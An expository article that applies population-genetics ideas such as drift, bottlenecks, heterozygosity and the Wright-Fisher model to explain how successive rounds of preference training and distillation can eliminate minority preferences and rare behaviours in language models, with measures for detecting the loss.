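# Preserving minority preferences and rare behaviours through successive rounds of preference training

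## How models are trained in rounds, and how small populations lose rare alleles

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), draws one, and repeats. Developers build it in two stages. During pre-training, it learns to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. During post-training, developers turn it into an assistant using example replies and judgements about which of two replies is better. Learning from those judgements is called preference training.

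Developers usually repeat post-training in rounds. In each round, the current model writes a batch of replies, people or other models rate them, and developers train the next model on the result. The new model then starts the next round. Because each new model is trained partly on text that an earlier model wrote, an answer that is uncommon in one round can become rarer in the next, or vanish. Population geneticists, who study mathematically how gene variants spread and disappear, have worked on a similar problem since the 1920s. Small populations lose rare variants, some because they harm their carriers and some by chance. The comparison suggests measures and hypotheses, but the hypotheses must be tested on language models directly.

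### Learning from examples and from comparisons

Suppose a user writes that her father can no longer live alone, and asks what she should do. Answer A recommends a good care home nearby. Answer B recommends that he move in with her. Suppose also that 90% of the people whom the model serves prefer A, that 10% prefer B, and that both groups have sensible reasons. (The figures are invented.)

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developers collect prompts with replies they want the model to imitate, and adjust the model's internal numbers, its weights, to make those replies more probable. A model that fits the data well also reproduces the proportions in it. If the collection holds a hundred answers to the question about the father, ninety of type A and ten of type B, such a model will write B about one time in ten.

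Comparing two replies is quicker than writing a good one, so developers gather pairwise preference data, in which a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that raters compared replies from two models and marked their preference on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "marginally better". Meta trained only on the two stronger grades. A hundred representative raters comparing A with B would cast ninety votes for A and ten for B.

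A reward model turns such votes into scores. It is a second model that reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out the usual link between scores and votes, the Bradley-Terry model:

p(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, and only their difference matters. A 90% vote for A fits a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, so the reward model learns that A is better than B by 2.2 points. It would learn the same number from a hundred identical people who each choose A nine times in ten, so the information that one group has a settled preference for B is lost. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise votes alone are not enough to identify the types of rater, and that raters must rank three or more replies.

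Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores. The model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards the replies with high scores. Since the reward model is imperfect, a model that chases its scores without restraint ends up with replies that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, most often the model as it stood after SFT. The quantity to maximise is

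average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y the reply, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence: the average, over replies that π writes, of the logarithm of how much more probable π makes them than π_ref does. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets its price. The penalty also bears on how much of answer B survives, because the reference model still gives B some probability. It is not universal, though. The developers of the Chinese model GLM-4.5 left the KL term out of their reinforcement learning for reasoning tasks, according to *GLM-4.5* (2025).

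Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and its derivation is short. The model that maximises the quantity above gives each reply the probability

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the score gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, and Z cancels because only differences count. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the two models and the votes:

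loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] )

For the question about the father, training pushes the expression inside the outer brackets (with A as the chosen reply) towards the same ln 9. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that RLHF trains a reward model on the preferences and then trains the language model against it, while DPO trains the language model on the preferences directly. In RLHF the model keeps writing new replies during training, whereas plain DPO works through a fixed set. Developers who want fresh replies for DPO have to train in rounds, stopping after each one to generate replies and collect new ratings before running DPO again.

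### Rounds in practice

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained its model in rounds, producing five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, the most recent model generated several answers to every prompt, and the best-scoring answers became training data, a procedure known as rejection sampling. Only the largest model generated answers, and the smaller models were trained on the ones selected.

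Llama 3 went through six rounds of post-training. In each, Meta collected new preference data and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. The latest model, or the best one for a given skill, generated between 10 and 30 replies per prompt, and the reward model selected one. Meta then ran SFT, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO). The report describes most of the training data as model-generated but doesn't give an overall share. People wrote 2.4% of the SFT data in languages other than English.

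Rejection sampling can nearly eliminate a minority answer. Suppose a model writes B one time in ten, and the reward model scores every A above every B. If training keeps only the highest-scoring of ten candidates per prompt, B is selected only when all ten are B, which happens once in ten billion prompts. Actual reward models also respond to wording, length and tone, so a well-written B will sometimes score higher than a clumsy A. Even so, B's share of the next round's data can still be lower than its 10% share of the candidates.

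NVIDIA relied on model output even more heavily. According to *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), its pipeline synthesised over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training, against roughly 20,000 human-annotated examples. Another company's model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, generated the first data. NVIDIA used that data to train an intermediate model, which then generated the data for the next one. NVIDIA generated example dialogues with greedy sampling, which takes the most probable token at every step, so a variant with a 10% share would hardly ever appear. Preference training then began with DPO, followed by three rounds of a modified DPO that accounts for the size of the gap between two replies' scores. Each of these three rounds started from the previous round's model and also used it as the reference. The penalty for moving away from the reference therefore limited the change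 within each round, but was measured from a new starting point each time.

Later reports describe the same practice in several forms, some of which use a model's outputs to train its successor. For GLM-4.5, developers ran reinforcement learning on agent tasks until progress levelled off, replaced the original SFT data with the improved model's responses, trained a new SFT model on them and resumed reinforcement learning. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes feeding successful outputs from preliminary reinforcement learning back into SFT as "a feedback loop". *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, uses the DeepSeek-R1 recipe (SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the model's best outputs, reinforcement learning again) as its example of a pipeline that looks linear but is really a loop. Anthropic's Claude produces conversations, responses and rankings of possible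 responses, all of which can be used to train future versions, according to *Claude's new constitution*.

Some developers train several specialist models and combine them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) both describe training separate experts and then transferring their abilities to a single student. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, the student learns from filtered text that the experts wrote. *GLM-5* (2026) reports a final stage in which the model relearns what earlier stages taught it, to limit how much it loses. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA trained more than ten specialist teachers, distilled them into one student, initialised new teachers from that student and distilled again. The chat teacher also went through several iterations of RLHF.

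Some companies also train on data written by other companies' models. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat examples, the Chinese model GLM-5 wrote several candidates per prompt and an NVIDIA reward model picked the best. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), from October, describes its SFT data as mostly synthetic: Kimi K3 wrote the solutions in mathematics and science, DeepSeek V4 Pro the proofs, GLM-5.2 the competitive programming, and recent Qwen, Kimi and Gemma models the chat replies. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), from the same month, still lists human-generated SFT data alongside synthetic data, but doesn't give the proportions.

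We can infer only a limited amount from this record because most of the documented loops concern mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can check the answer. Questions like the one about the father belong to the chat data, which the reports treat more briefly. There are also few rounds, between two and six per release where the reports give a number. The chain is longer if one counts the teacher models, which had learned from earlier models, but nobody has published a full lineage.

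Results also depend on what passes from one round to the next. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the loop. In one, every round restarts from the same initial model, so only the generated text carries over. In the other, training continues from the last round's weights. The paper's results differ sharply between the two. Developers use both. The student in Step 3.5 Flash restarts from a checkpoint that predates the experts, while the last three rounds of Nemotron-4 continue from the previous round's weights.

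### One breeding pair

An allele is one version of a gene. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, and an allele's frequency is its share of all the copies in the population. The two processes of change that matter most here are selection and drift. Selection changes an allele's frequency because its carriers leave more or fewer offspring than others. Drift changes it through chance alone, because the parents of the next generation are a finite sample whose copies rarely match the old proportions exactly. Drift is stronger in smaller populations. When an allele reaches a frequency of 100%, it has gone to fixation, and its alternatives are gone until a new mutation or an immigrant brings them back.

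The black robin of the Chatham Islands, off New Zealand, illustrates these effects. *Human-Assisted Spread of a Maladaptive Behavior in a Critically Endangered Bird* (Massaro, Sainudiin and colleagues, 2013) recounts that the species went through a bottleneck in 1980, when only one breeding pair remained. Two birds carry four copies of a typical gene between them. If an allele had a frequency of 10% beforehand and the pair was a random draw, the chance that neither bird carried it was 0.9 to the fourth power, or 66%. A harmless or even useful allele could disappear at these odds. *Genomic trajectories of a near-extinction event in the Chatham Island black robin* compared museum specimens with living birds and found a significant drop in heterozygosity, a measure of genetic variety, which is consistent with the breeding records.

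The robins lost variety to chance in the bottleneck, and afterwards some females laid eggs on the rims of their nests. Rim eggs left in place never hatched, so selection against the habit was about as strong as it can be. Conservation workers needed every chick, so they moved the eggs into the nests, where they hatched. The population grew quickly, and by 1989 more than half of the females were laying on the rim. Massaro and colleagues present the case as a warning, because moving the eggs had relaxed selection against a harmful trait. If the trait had reached fixation, the species could have become dependent on human help to breed.

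### What corresponds to what

In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), Gilestro, a biologist at Imperial College London, gives the most detailed account of the parallel between population genetics and language models. An item of knowledge or a mode of behaviour corresponds to an allele, and training on a finite sample of an earlier model's output corresponds to genetic drift. The table adapts this parallel to preference training.

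| Genetics | Training in rounds | The question about the father |
|---|---|---|
| Allele | Variant: one of the alternative stances or behaviours on the same kind of prompt | Answer A or answer B |
| Allele frequency | Probability of the variant | The model writes B 10% of the time |
| Generation | Round | Generate, rate, train the next model |
| Drift | Chance differences between a finite sample and its source | Ten sampled answers happen to include no B |
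| Selection | Raters, a reward model or a filter favour a variant | The reward model scores A higher |
| Bottleneck | Few samples, raters or teacher models pass on everything | One teacher writes all the replies |
| Fixation | One variant takes practically all the probability | The model always writes A |
| Immigration | Real data: human-made or independently verified examples | People who prefer B write some of the new replies |

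"Population" can mean three things here, so an estimate of how fast variety disappears has to specify which one it uses. In Gilestro's model, the population is the training sample. If a model that writes B 10% of the time contributes ten answers, there is a 35% chance that none of them is B. The population can also be the pool of raters. If 10% of potential raters prefer B, there is a 59% chance that five drawn at random will include nobody who does, however many replies the five judge. Or it can be the model's output distribution, meaning the probability that the model gives each variant. These populations can differ greatly in size within one pipeline. The later preference rounds of Nemotron-4 used 300,000 examples, but a single reward model, trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples, had ranked most of them.

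The parallel is inexact because a language model can write an answer that was missing from its latest training sample, whereas a robin chick cannot inherit an allele that neither parent carries, barring new mutations. The model can do this because pre-training has left traces of many views in its weights and because networks generalise. Gilestro found that small networks trained to generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. A model may therefore still be able to produce a variant that is absent from the sample, and we can find out only by testing the model.

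### Whose variant, and what it means to keep it

Minority preferences and rare behaviours are easy to confuse. A minority preference is one that few people hold, such as the 10% who want B, while a rare behaviour is one the model produces with low probability, whoever wants it. The two often do not coincide. A model could write B half the time although few people prefer it, or seldom admit that it does not know something although most users would like it to. There are also rare behaviours that nobody wants. The developers of GLM-4.5 built a special stage of reinforcement learning to remove language mixing, excessive repetition and formatting mistakes, which often appeared in less than 1% of outputs. Evidence that training removes rare outputs is therefore not enough to show that it removes minority values, and a remedy that protects everything rare would also protect the faults.

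Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define three ways a model can keep the right variant once we have identified it.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model has it if its response covers all the reasonable answers to a question. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Asked about the father, such a model describes both the care home and the move into the daughter's house. This approach suits advice, but it needs room for a long reply and somebody to decide which answers are reasonable. If too many answers count as reasonable, weak positions can seem as well supported as strong ones.

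Steerable pluralism means that a model's reply faithfully reflects a perspective when the prompt names it. A user who explains that in her family children take in their parents should get a competent version of B, without a discussion of the merits of care homes. Developers still have to choose which perspectives to allow. Broad labels, such as "answer as an Asian daughter would", also encourage stereotypes.

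A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as the members of a chosen reference group do. If 90% of the group would answer A and 10% would answer B, a hundred fresh replies from the model would contain about ninety As and ten Bs. Researchers who use models to simulate surveys need this property. It is less clearly desirable for a general assistant. Sorensen and colleagues ask who the target population of a product like ChatGPT would be, and they point out that matching a population also reproduces its harmful opinions in proportion.

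Counting variants the way geneticists count alleles fits the distributional kind most closely and can mislead about the others. Suppose a model always answers the daughter with the same balanced summary of A and B. A measure of variety across its replies would be zero, even though every reply includes B. A model that writes A whenever the prompt leaves the matter open, but writes a faithful B on request, also scores zero. It no longer produces B by default, but users who know to ask can still get it.

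## Measuring what has been lost

Suppose a model takes eleven stances on the question about the father. It recommends a care home 90% of the time and each of ten alternatives 1% of the time, such as moving in with his daughter, having her move in with him, having her siblings take turns, or employing a live-in carer. Developers draw 50 replies from this model and train its successor only on those. Assume for now that the successor copies the proportions in those replies exactly. This bottleneck looks mild by one standard measure and severe by another.

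### Heterozygosity and richness

Heterozygosity is the probability that two random draws are different variants. If p_i is the frequency of variant i,

H = 1 − Σ p_i²

For this model, H = 1 − (0.9² + 10 × 0.01²) = 0.189, so two fresh replies to the same question take different stances about 19% of the time. Richness is the number of distinct variants, here 11.

A stance with a 1% share is absent from all 50 replies with probability 0.99^50 = 0.605, so it survives with probability 0.395. The care home stance is practically certain to survive. Expected richness after the bottleneck is therefore 1 + 10 × 0.395, or about 5 of the original 11 stances. Expected heterozygosity falls by only 1/50, or 2%, from 0.189 to 0.185.

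The two measures diverge because heterozygosity squares the frequencies. The care home contributes 0.81 to the sum of squares, and the ten rare stances together contribute 0.001. If one rare stance took over the whole 10% and the other nine vanished, H would still be 0.180. Average diversity can therefore stay almost constant while most minority stances disappear. The 2% drop would also be hard to notice in a single run, because a sample of 50 replies could easily contain 43 or 47 care-home replies, which give heterozygosities of about 0.26 and 0.12.

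Conservation geneticists ran into the same problem with captive and endangered animals. Allendorf (1986), in *Genetic drift and the loss of alleles versus heterozygosity*, compared the two measures for populations that shrink to N animals, which carry 2N copies of each gene. NIMBioS's *POPULATION BOTTLENECKS*, a teaching page from an American research institute, sets out the formulas for a gene with n alleles:

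expected heterozygosity afterwards = H × (1 − 1/(2N))

expected number of alleles afterwards = n − Σ (1 − p_j)^(2N)

Setting 2N to 50 gives the figures for the model. A single breeding pair, like the last black robins, keeps 75% of heterozygosity on average. But if a gene had five or more equally common alleles, the pair keeps on average fewer than half of those beyond the first.

According to Allendorf, heterozygosity is a good guide to how well a population can respond to selection right after a bottleneck, while the number of remaining alleles (richness) matters for its long-term response. By analogy, a model's heterozygosity would indicate how far the next round of preference training can shift the balance between common answers, and its richness would indicate which stances are still available to later rounds in the model's own output.

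Low frequency alone is not evidence that selection is removing an allele, or that it should. Rarity is therefore no reason to assume that rare alleles are mostly harmful and not worth conserving. Fuerst and Maruyama (1986), in *Considerations on the Conservation of Alleles and of Genic Heterozygosity*, calculated the allele frequencies to expect if all alleles were equally good for their carriers. In a population with a heterozygosity of 0.10, about a quarter of the alleles would still have frequencies below 5%.

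### Correcting richness for sample size

Richness has a practical drawback, which is that it grows with the number of replies one examines. The expected number of variants in m draws is

S(m) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^m]

The eleven-stance model would produce about 2.5 different stances in 16 replies, 5 in 50 and 7.3 in 100. A researcher who compared 100 replies from an old model with 16 from a new one would find a steep decline in the number of stances even if the two models were identical.

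Rarefaction, a technique from ecology, removes this artefact by reducing the larger sample to the size of the smaller one. If a sample of n replies contains n_i of variant i, the expected richness of a random subsample of m replies is the sum over variants of 1 − C(n − n_i, m)/C(n, m), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Equal sample sizes can still be unfair, as Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, point out. The same number of draws may exhaust a model with little variety and barely begin to describe a varied one, which makes the gap between them look too small. They equalise coverage instead, meaning the share of a model's total probability that belongs to variants already in the sample. Their estimate of it uses the number of variants that occur exactly once (f1) and exactly twice (f2):

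coverage = 1 − (f1/n) × (n − 1)f1 / [(n − 1)f1 + 2f2]

Suppose the 50 replies contain 45 for the care home, two for one rare stance and one each for three others. Then f1 is 3, f2 is 1, and the estimate is 94%. This happens to be exactly right, because six stances with 1% each are missing. The formula estimates their combined share without identifying them. Wright and colleagues then cut every model's sample down to the lowest coverage that any model reached.

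Sampling settings can remove rare variants before anyone counts them. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 replies per prompt, which gives a 1% stance only a 15% chance of appearing. They also used a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach 95% probability. If the stance on the father depended on a single token, this temperature would raise the probability of the care home above 99%, and the top-p cut-off would then remove all ten alternatives. These settings are suitable for comparing common answers, but they cannot show whether a 1% stance still exists.

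### The effective number of variants

Richness counts a stance with a 1% share as fully as one with 90%, while heterozygosity almost ignores it. Ecologists place both on one scale with the Hill numbers, which Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, define as

D_q = (Σ p_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The result is an effective number of variants, so a model with D_q = 3 is as diverse, by that measure, as one with three equally common variants. The order q sets how much weight rare variants get. At q = 0 the formula gives richness. As q approaches 1 it becomes the exponential of the Shannon entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i. At q = 2 it equals 1/(1 − H), and for infinite q it is one divided by the share of the most common variant.

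The table shows these measures for the model before the bottleneck, for the sample of 50 described above, and for a model in which a single rare stance accounts for the whole 10%.

| Measure | Eleven stances | Sample of 50 | One rare stance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richness (q = 0) | 11 | 5 | 2 |
| Effective number, q = 0.5 | 3.80 | 2.47 | 1.60 |
| Effective number, q = 1 (entropy) | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
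| Effective number, q = 2 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.22 |
| Effective number, infinite q | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Heterozygosity | 0.189 | 0.187 | 0.180 |

Entropy lies in between. It falls noticeably, from 1.74 to 1.38, when nine stances vanish, but it would be hard to guess from those two values alone that so many had gone. Orders below 1 are better suited to minority variants, but they cannot make up for too small a sample, because a stance that never appeared in it contributes nothing at any order.

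### Comparing several models

A stance that one model has lost may survive in another. Geneticists call an allele found in only one of several populations a private allele. The counterpart for models is a variant that only one model in a collection produces, so withdrawing that model would remove the variant from the collection. Private variants are rare almost by definition, and small samples make some shared variants look private. If a researcher drew two batches of 50 replies from the eleven-stance model, an average of nearly five stances would occur in one batch but not the other.

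The fixation index, F_ST, expresses how much of the total variety lies between populations:

F_ST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

H_S is the average heterozygosity within the populations, and H_T is the heterozygosity of all the populations pooled in equal parts. If one model always recommends the care home and another always recommends moving in with the daughter, H_S is 0, H_T is 0.5 and F_ST is 1. If one model gives each answer as often as the other does, F_ST is 0.

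F_ST is calculated from heterozygosities, so common variants dominate it too. If two models both recommend the care home 90% of the time and each keeps a different rare stance at 10%, they share no minority stance, yet H_S is 0.180, H_T is 0.185 and F_ST is less than 0.03. A low value is therefore poor evidence that two models preserve the same minority stances. A high value is also ambiguous, because bottlenecks are a known disturbance of the index, as described in *Relationships between intrapopulational and interpopulational genetic diversity in man* (Livshits and Nei, 1990). Two models could differ because their developers wanted different values, or because each learned from a narrow sample.

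Training several models separately from the same starting point may not protect rare variants. Fuerst and Maruyama note that small populations drawn from one source tend to end up alike, because each keeps the common alleles and loses most of the rare ones.

### Effective population size and signs of a past bottleneck

The measures so far describe a state. The effective population size describes the strength of drift: it is the size of an ideal, randomly sampled population that would drift as fast as the one studied. In the ideal case a variant with frequency p changes by chance from one round to the next with variance p(1 − p)/n, where n is the number of samples. One can turn this round and estimate

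n_e = p(1 − p) / V

where V is the variance of the frequency after one round, across repeated runs from the same model. Suppose a stance starts at 10% in every run and ends with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points. The effective size is then about 50, even if each run used 10,000 replies. Near-duplicate replies or a single dominant teacher could produce such a gap.

When the number of replies changes from round to round, the long-run effective size is the harmonic mean of the round sizes, so the smallest rounds affect it most. Two rounds with 10,000 replies and one with 50 have an effective size of about 150. Selection by a reward model also changes frequencies, which complicates the estimate. Repeated runs help separate selection from drift, because a shift that all runs share points to selection, while scatter between runs points to drift.

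Geneticists often have no record of the earlier population and must infer a bottleneck from its survivors. Nei, Maruyama and Chakraborty (1975), in *The bottleneck effect and genetic variability in populations*, give the expected heterozygosity of an undisturbed population as 4Nv/(4Nv + 1), where N is the effective size and v the mutation rate, assuming every mutation creates a new allele. A bottleneck removes alleles faster than it reduces heterozygosity, so for a while the survivors have more heterozygosity than an undisturbed population with the same number of alleles would have.

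Cornuet and Luikart (1996), in *Description and power analysis of two tests for detecting recent population bottlenecks*, turned this excess into a test. It needs the heterozygosity and the number of alleles at several loci, meaning positions in the genome. Piry, Luikart and Cornuet, in *BOTTLENECK*, describe the program that carries it out. For each locus the program simulates undisturbed populations with the observed number of alleles, and computes

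(H_observed − H_expected) / SD

where SD is the standard deviation across the simulations. One version of the test asks whether too many loci have an excess, and another whether the average of these standardised differences is above zero. The signal fades as the population settles into a new balance. Luikart, Allendorf and colleagues, in *Distortion of allele frequency distributions provides a test for recent population bottlenecks*, add a check on the shape of the distribution. After a bottleneck, alleles with frequencies below 10% become scarcer than alleles in some middle range, such as 10% to 20%.

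The test transfers badly to language models, where prompts would take the place of loci. It assumes a balance between mutation and drift, and no one has shown that a language model's answers ever reach one. The sample of 50 replies has just come through a bottleneck and contains five stances, with a heterozygosity of 0.187. An undisturbed population with five alleles in 50 copies would have a heterozygosity of roughly 0.5. An excess of heterozygosity would indicate a bottleneck, but the test would find a large deficit here because the model's answers were unevenly distributed from the start. *An empirical evaluation of effective population size estimators* reports that the test did not detect known bottlenecks even in animals, and that the check on the shape of the distribution did better.

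Developers rarely need to infer losses indirectly, because they can store the earlier model and compare it with the later one. In genetics, comparing samples from two dates is a powerful way to detect a population bottleneck. *Usefulness of molecular markers for detecting population bottlenecks* describes a test of whether allele frequencies vary more between two dates than expected. With five loci and 30 animals sampled at each date, the test had an 85% chance of detecting a bottleneck with an effective population size of 10. It was almost ten times as powerful as a common test for loss of heterozygosity. Tests that count lost alleles were generally the second most powerful.

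### Measures used on language models

Estève, de Marneffe and Melnik (2025), in *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing*, reviewed more than 300 papers and found that richness and average distance were the most common families of measures. Almost no papers used measures of balance alone, meaning how evenly the variants share the total.

Average distance is usually computed from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researcher computes the distance between every pair of replies and takes the mean. If replies with the same stance had distance 0 and all others distance 1, this mean would be the heterozygosity. Average distance therefore responds mainly to common variants, and it also picks up differences in wording within a stance. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) note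 in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a set of replies with a dominant idea and a tail of rare ones can have the same average similarity as a set that repeats a single idea in slightly different words.

The Vendi score also uses similarities between replies, but converts them into an effective number. One arranges the similarities in a table with a row and a column for every reply, divides the table by the number of replies, and computes its eigenvalues, which describe how the replies spread over independent directions. The eigenvalues replace the frequencies in the Hill formula. When replies are either identical or completely different, the eigenvalues equal the frequencies and the score is an ordinary Hill number. *The Vendi Score* (2022) introduced the version of order q = 1, which shares entropy's weakness with rare variants. In a test with coloured shapes,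 Pasarkar and Dieng found that this version scored about 3 for a collection of four classes, one of them very rare. Orders below 1 gave the right number, and they recommend values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity. Scores at these low orders also rise when members of one class become less alike, so rewordings of the same stance can inflate them.

Counts of distinct words and phrases measure variety of wording, which can differ from variety of content. Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 on a story-writing task. Between the base model and a fully trained version, their phrase-based measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while average embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the trained model used more varied language to tell more similar stories. Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge that their four measures can detect narrowing but cannot show which perspectives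 are lost.

A stance distribution shows which stances a model has lost. The researcher assigns each reply to a stance and reports the share of every stance, ideally beside the shares in a chosen group of people. Reporting these shares instead of a single number distinguishes a model that stopped suggesting the live-in carer from one that stopped suggesting the daughter's house. The distribution can detect changes in both rare and common stances if the sample is large enough.

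### When surviving variants flatter a model

Unlike the successor in the example, real networks do not copy their training sample exactly. They can give some probability to items they have never seen, which Gilestro calls smoothing, and this makes a count of surviving variants misleading. In one of his networks, the count did not even rise consistently as he added real data. A network can also keep every variant but in badly wrong proportions.

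If a successor gave the care home 99.9% and each of the ten other stances 0.01%, richness would still be 11 because every stance would have a probability above zero. But a user who asked a hundred times would see an average of only 1.1 different stances, compared with 7.3 before. Measuring richness at a fixed number of draws captures this loss.

Gilestro's own solution is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model, Σ p*_i ln(p*_i / p_i), where p* is the true frequency and p the model's. It averages over the true distribution, so a neglected variant counts in proportion to how common it should be. The penalty in preference training uses the opposite direction, which averages over what the model writes. With the original model as the true distribution, Gilestro's measure gives 0.37 for the imagined successor. The opposite direction gives only 0.10, because the successor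 hardly ever writes the stances that it neglects. For minority preferences, the true distribution has to be the views of a chosen group of people.

An image generator in the same experiments concentrated on its most common outputs instead of smoothing, so it lost variety faster than sampling alone predicts. Researchers therefore have to establish whether a given model smooths or concentrates before they interpret its count.

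### What counts as one variant

All these measures depend on which replies the researcher counts as the same. In the example, a researcher could merge the ten rare stances into one, "keep him out of a care home". Richness would then be 2, the merged stance would survive the 50-sample bottleneck with a probability above 99%, and the measures would miss the loss of six separate family arrangements. Another researcher could split "move in with the daughter" by whether the father pays rent, and find many more losses. Neither choice is wrong in general, and the right one depends on which differences matter to the people who hold the views.

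Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, distinguish two cases. When the possible answers can be at least roughly listed, as with famous physicists, diversity is how much of the list a model covers. When the possible answers are unlimited, they must be grouped into classes. For example, the 200 or more known proofs that there are infinitely many primes can be grouped by strategy. Kirsten and colleagues rely on an outside judge to decide which answers are valid.

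Wright and colleagues automate the grouping. A language model breaks each reply into single claims, and a second model puts two claims in the same class if each implies the other. This works for statements about the world, but two people can share a stance on the father and support it with entirely different claims. Wright and colleagues also estimate that the method left out about 14% of the claims that belonged in an existing class, and these omitted claims look like rare variants. Mislabelled replies can also look like rare variants. If a classifier assigns one care-home reply in a hundred to the live-in carer, that stance will appear to have a 0.9% share even after the model has dropped it.

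Diversity is also harder to measure when replies offer several answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, collected 750 replies and had a language model label what each one compared time to. The effective number was 6.23 when they counted every comparison, but 1.86 when they counted only the 617 replies that committed to one metaphor. Most of the rare comparisons came from five models that tended to answer with a list of options. Such lists serve Overton pluralism, but counting their items does little to show what a model recommends when it has to choose.

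A definition of loss must also specify the prompt. Kirsten and colleagues distinguish the answers a model gives to ordinary prompts, including when many users ask the same thing, from those it gives only when asked for alternatives. Both conditions must be measured to distinguish variants the model has lost from those it now produces only on request.

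## Mathematical models of loss by chance

Suppose developers train each new model only on replies that the previous model wrote, and nobody rates or filters those replies. Nothing favours the care home over the live-in carer, but the eleven-stance model loses more than half of its stances in a single round of 50 replies. Population geneticists worked out about a century ago how such losses add up over generations, and their mathematical model applies to retraining almost unchanged.

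### Retraining as the Wright-Fisher process

The Wright-Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, describes a population of fixed size that replaces itself completely in every generation. *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* compares the process to drawing coloured balls from a bag. One picks a gene at random, puts a copy of it into the next generation, returns the original to the bag, and repeats until the next generation is as large as the present one.

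Retraining follows the same steps if developers sample replies at the old model's own probabilities, train a new model on all of them, and the new model reproduces their proportions exactly. Let p be a stance's share of the old model's output and M the number of replies in the training sample. The number of sampled replies that take the stance, K, follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in M tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The stance's share of the new model's output is K/M.

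On average K is Mp, so the expected share stays at p in this round and in all later ones. The actual share wanders. Its variance in one round is p(1 − p)/M, and because each round starts where the last one ended, the deviations accumulate:

variance of the share after k rounds = p(1 − p) × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^k]

If K happens to be zero, the new model never takes the stance and so cannot pass it on. The loss is permanent. Its probability in one round is

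(1 − p)^M

A stance with a 1% share has a 13% chance of vanishing when M is 200. When M is 100,000, the chance is less than one in 10^400.

A similar argument gives the decline in heterozygosity. Two random replies from the new model trace back to two of the M training replies. With probability 1/M they trace back to the same one, and then they must agree. Otherwise they trace back to two independent replies from the old model, which differ with probability H. Expected heterozygosity therefore shrinks by the same factor in every round:

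H after k rounds = H × (1 − 1/M)^k

Drift ends only when a single stance remains. According to *Population genetics* (2024), each copy present at the start has an equal chance of taking over the population. A stance with a 1% share therefore has a 1% chance of becoming the only one and a 99% chance of eventually disappearing.

These results are exact for a learner that copies its sample, but we cannot prove mathematically that a language model learns this way. Gilestro reproduced the smoothing and concentrating of his networks by adding one parameter for each to the copying step. Smoothing, modelled with a mutation rate, slows the loss of variants, while concentrating, modelled with a temperature, speeds it up. With mutation, a variant whose share has fallen to zero can reappear.

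### Replacing only part of the text

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, extends the process to a body of text that changes only in part. In each round a model learns from the current text and writes M new words, which replace a share α of the text. If p is the frequency of a word, or of any group of words, its frequency in the next round is

p′ = (1 − α)p + αK/M

Only the second term is random. The variance of K/M is p(1 − p)/M, and multiplying by α multiplies the variance by α². The effective population size is p(1 − p) divided by the variance, so

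n_e = p(1 − p) / [α²p(1 − p)/M] = M/α²

If the new words replace a quarter of the text, the frequencies drift as slowly as they would if 16 times as many new words replaced all of it. A word missing from the new batch keeps three quarters of its old frequency, so one unlucky sample can't remove it.

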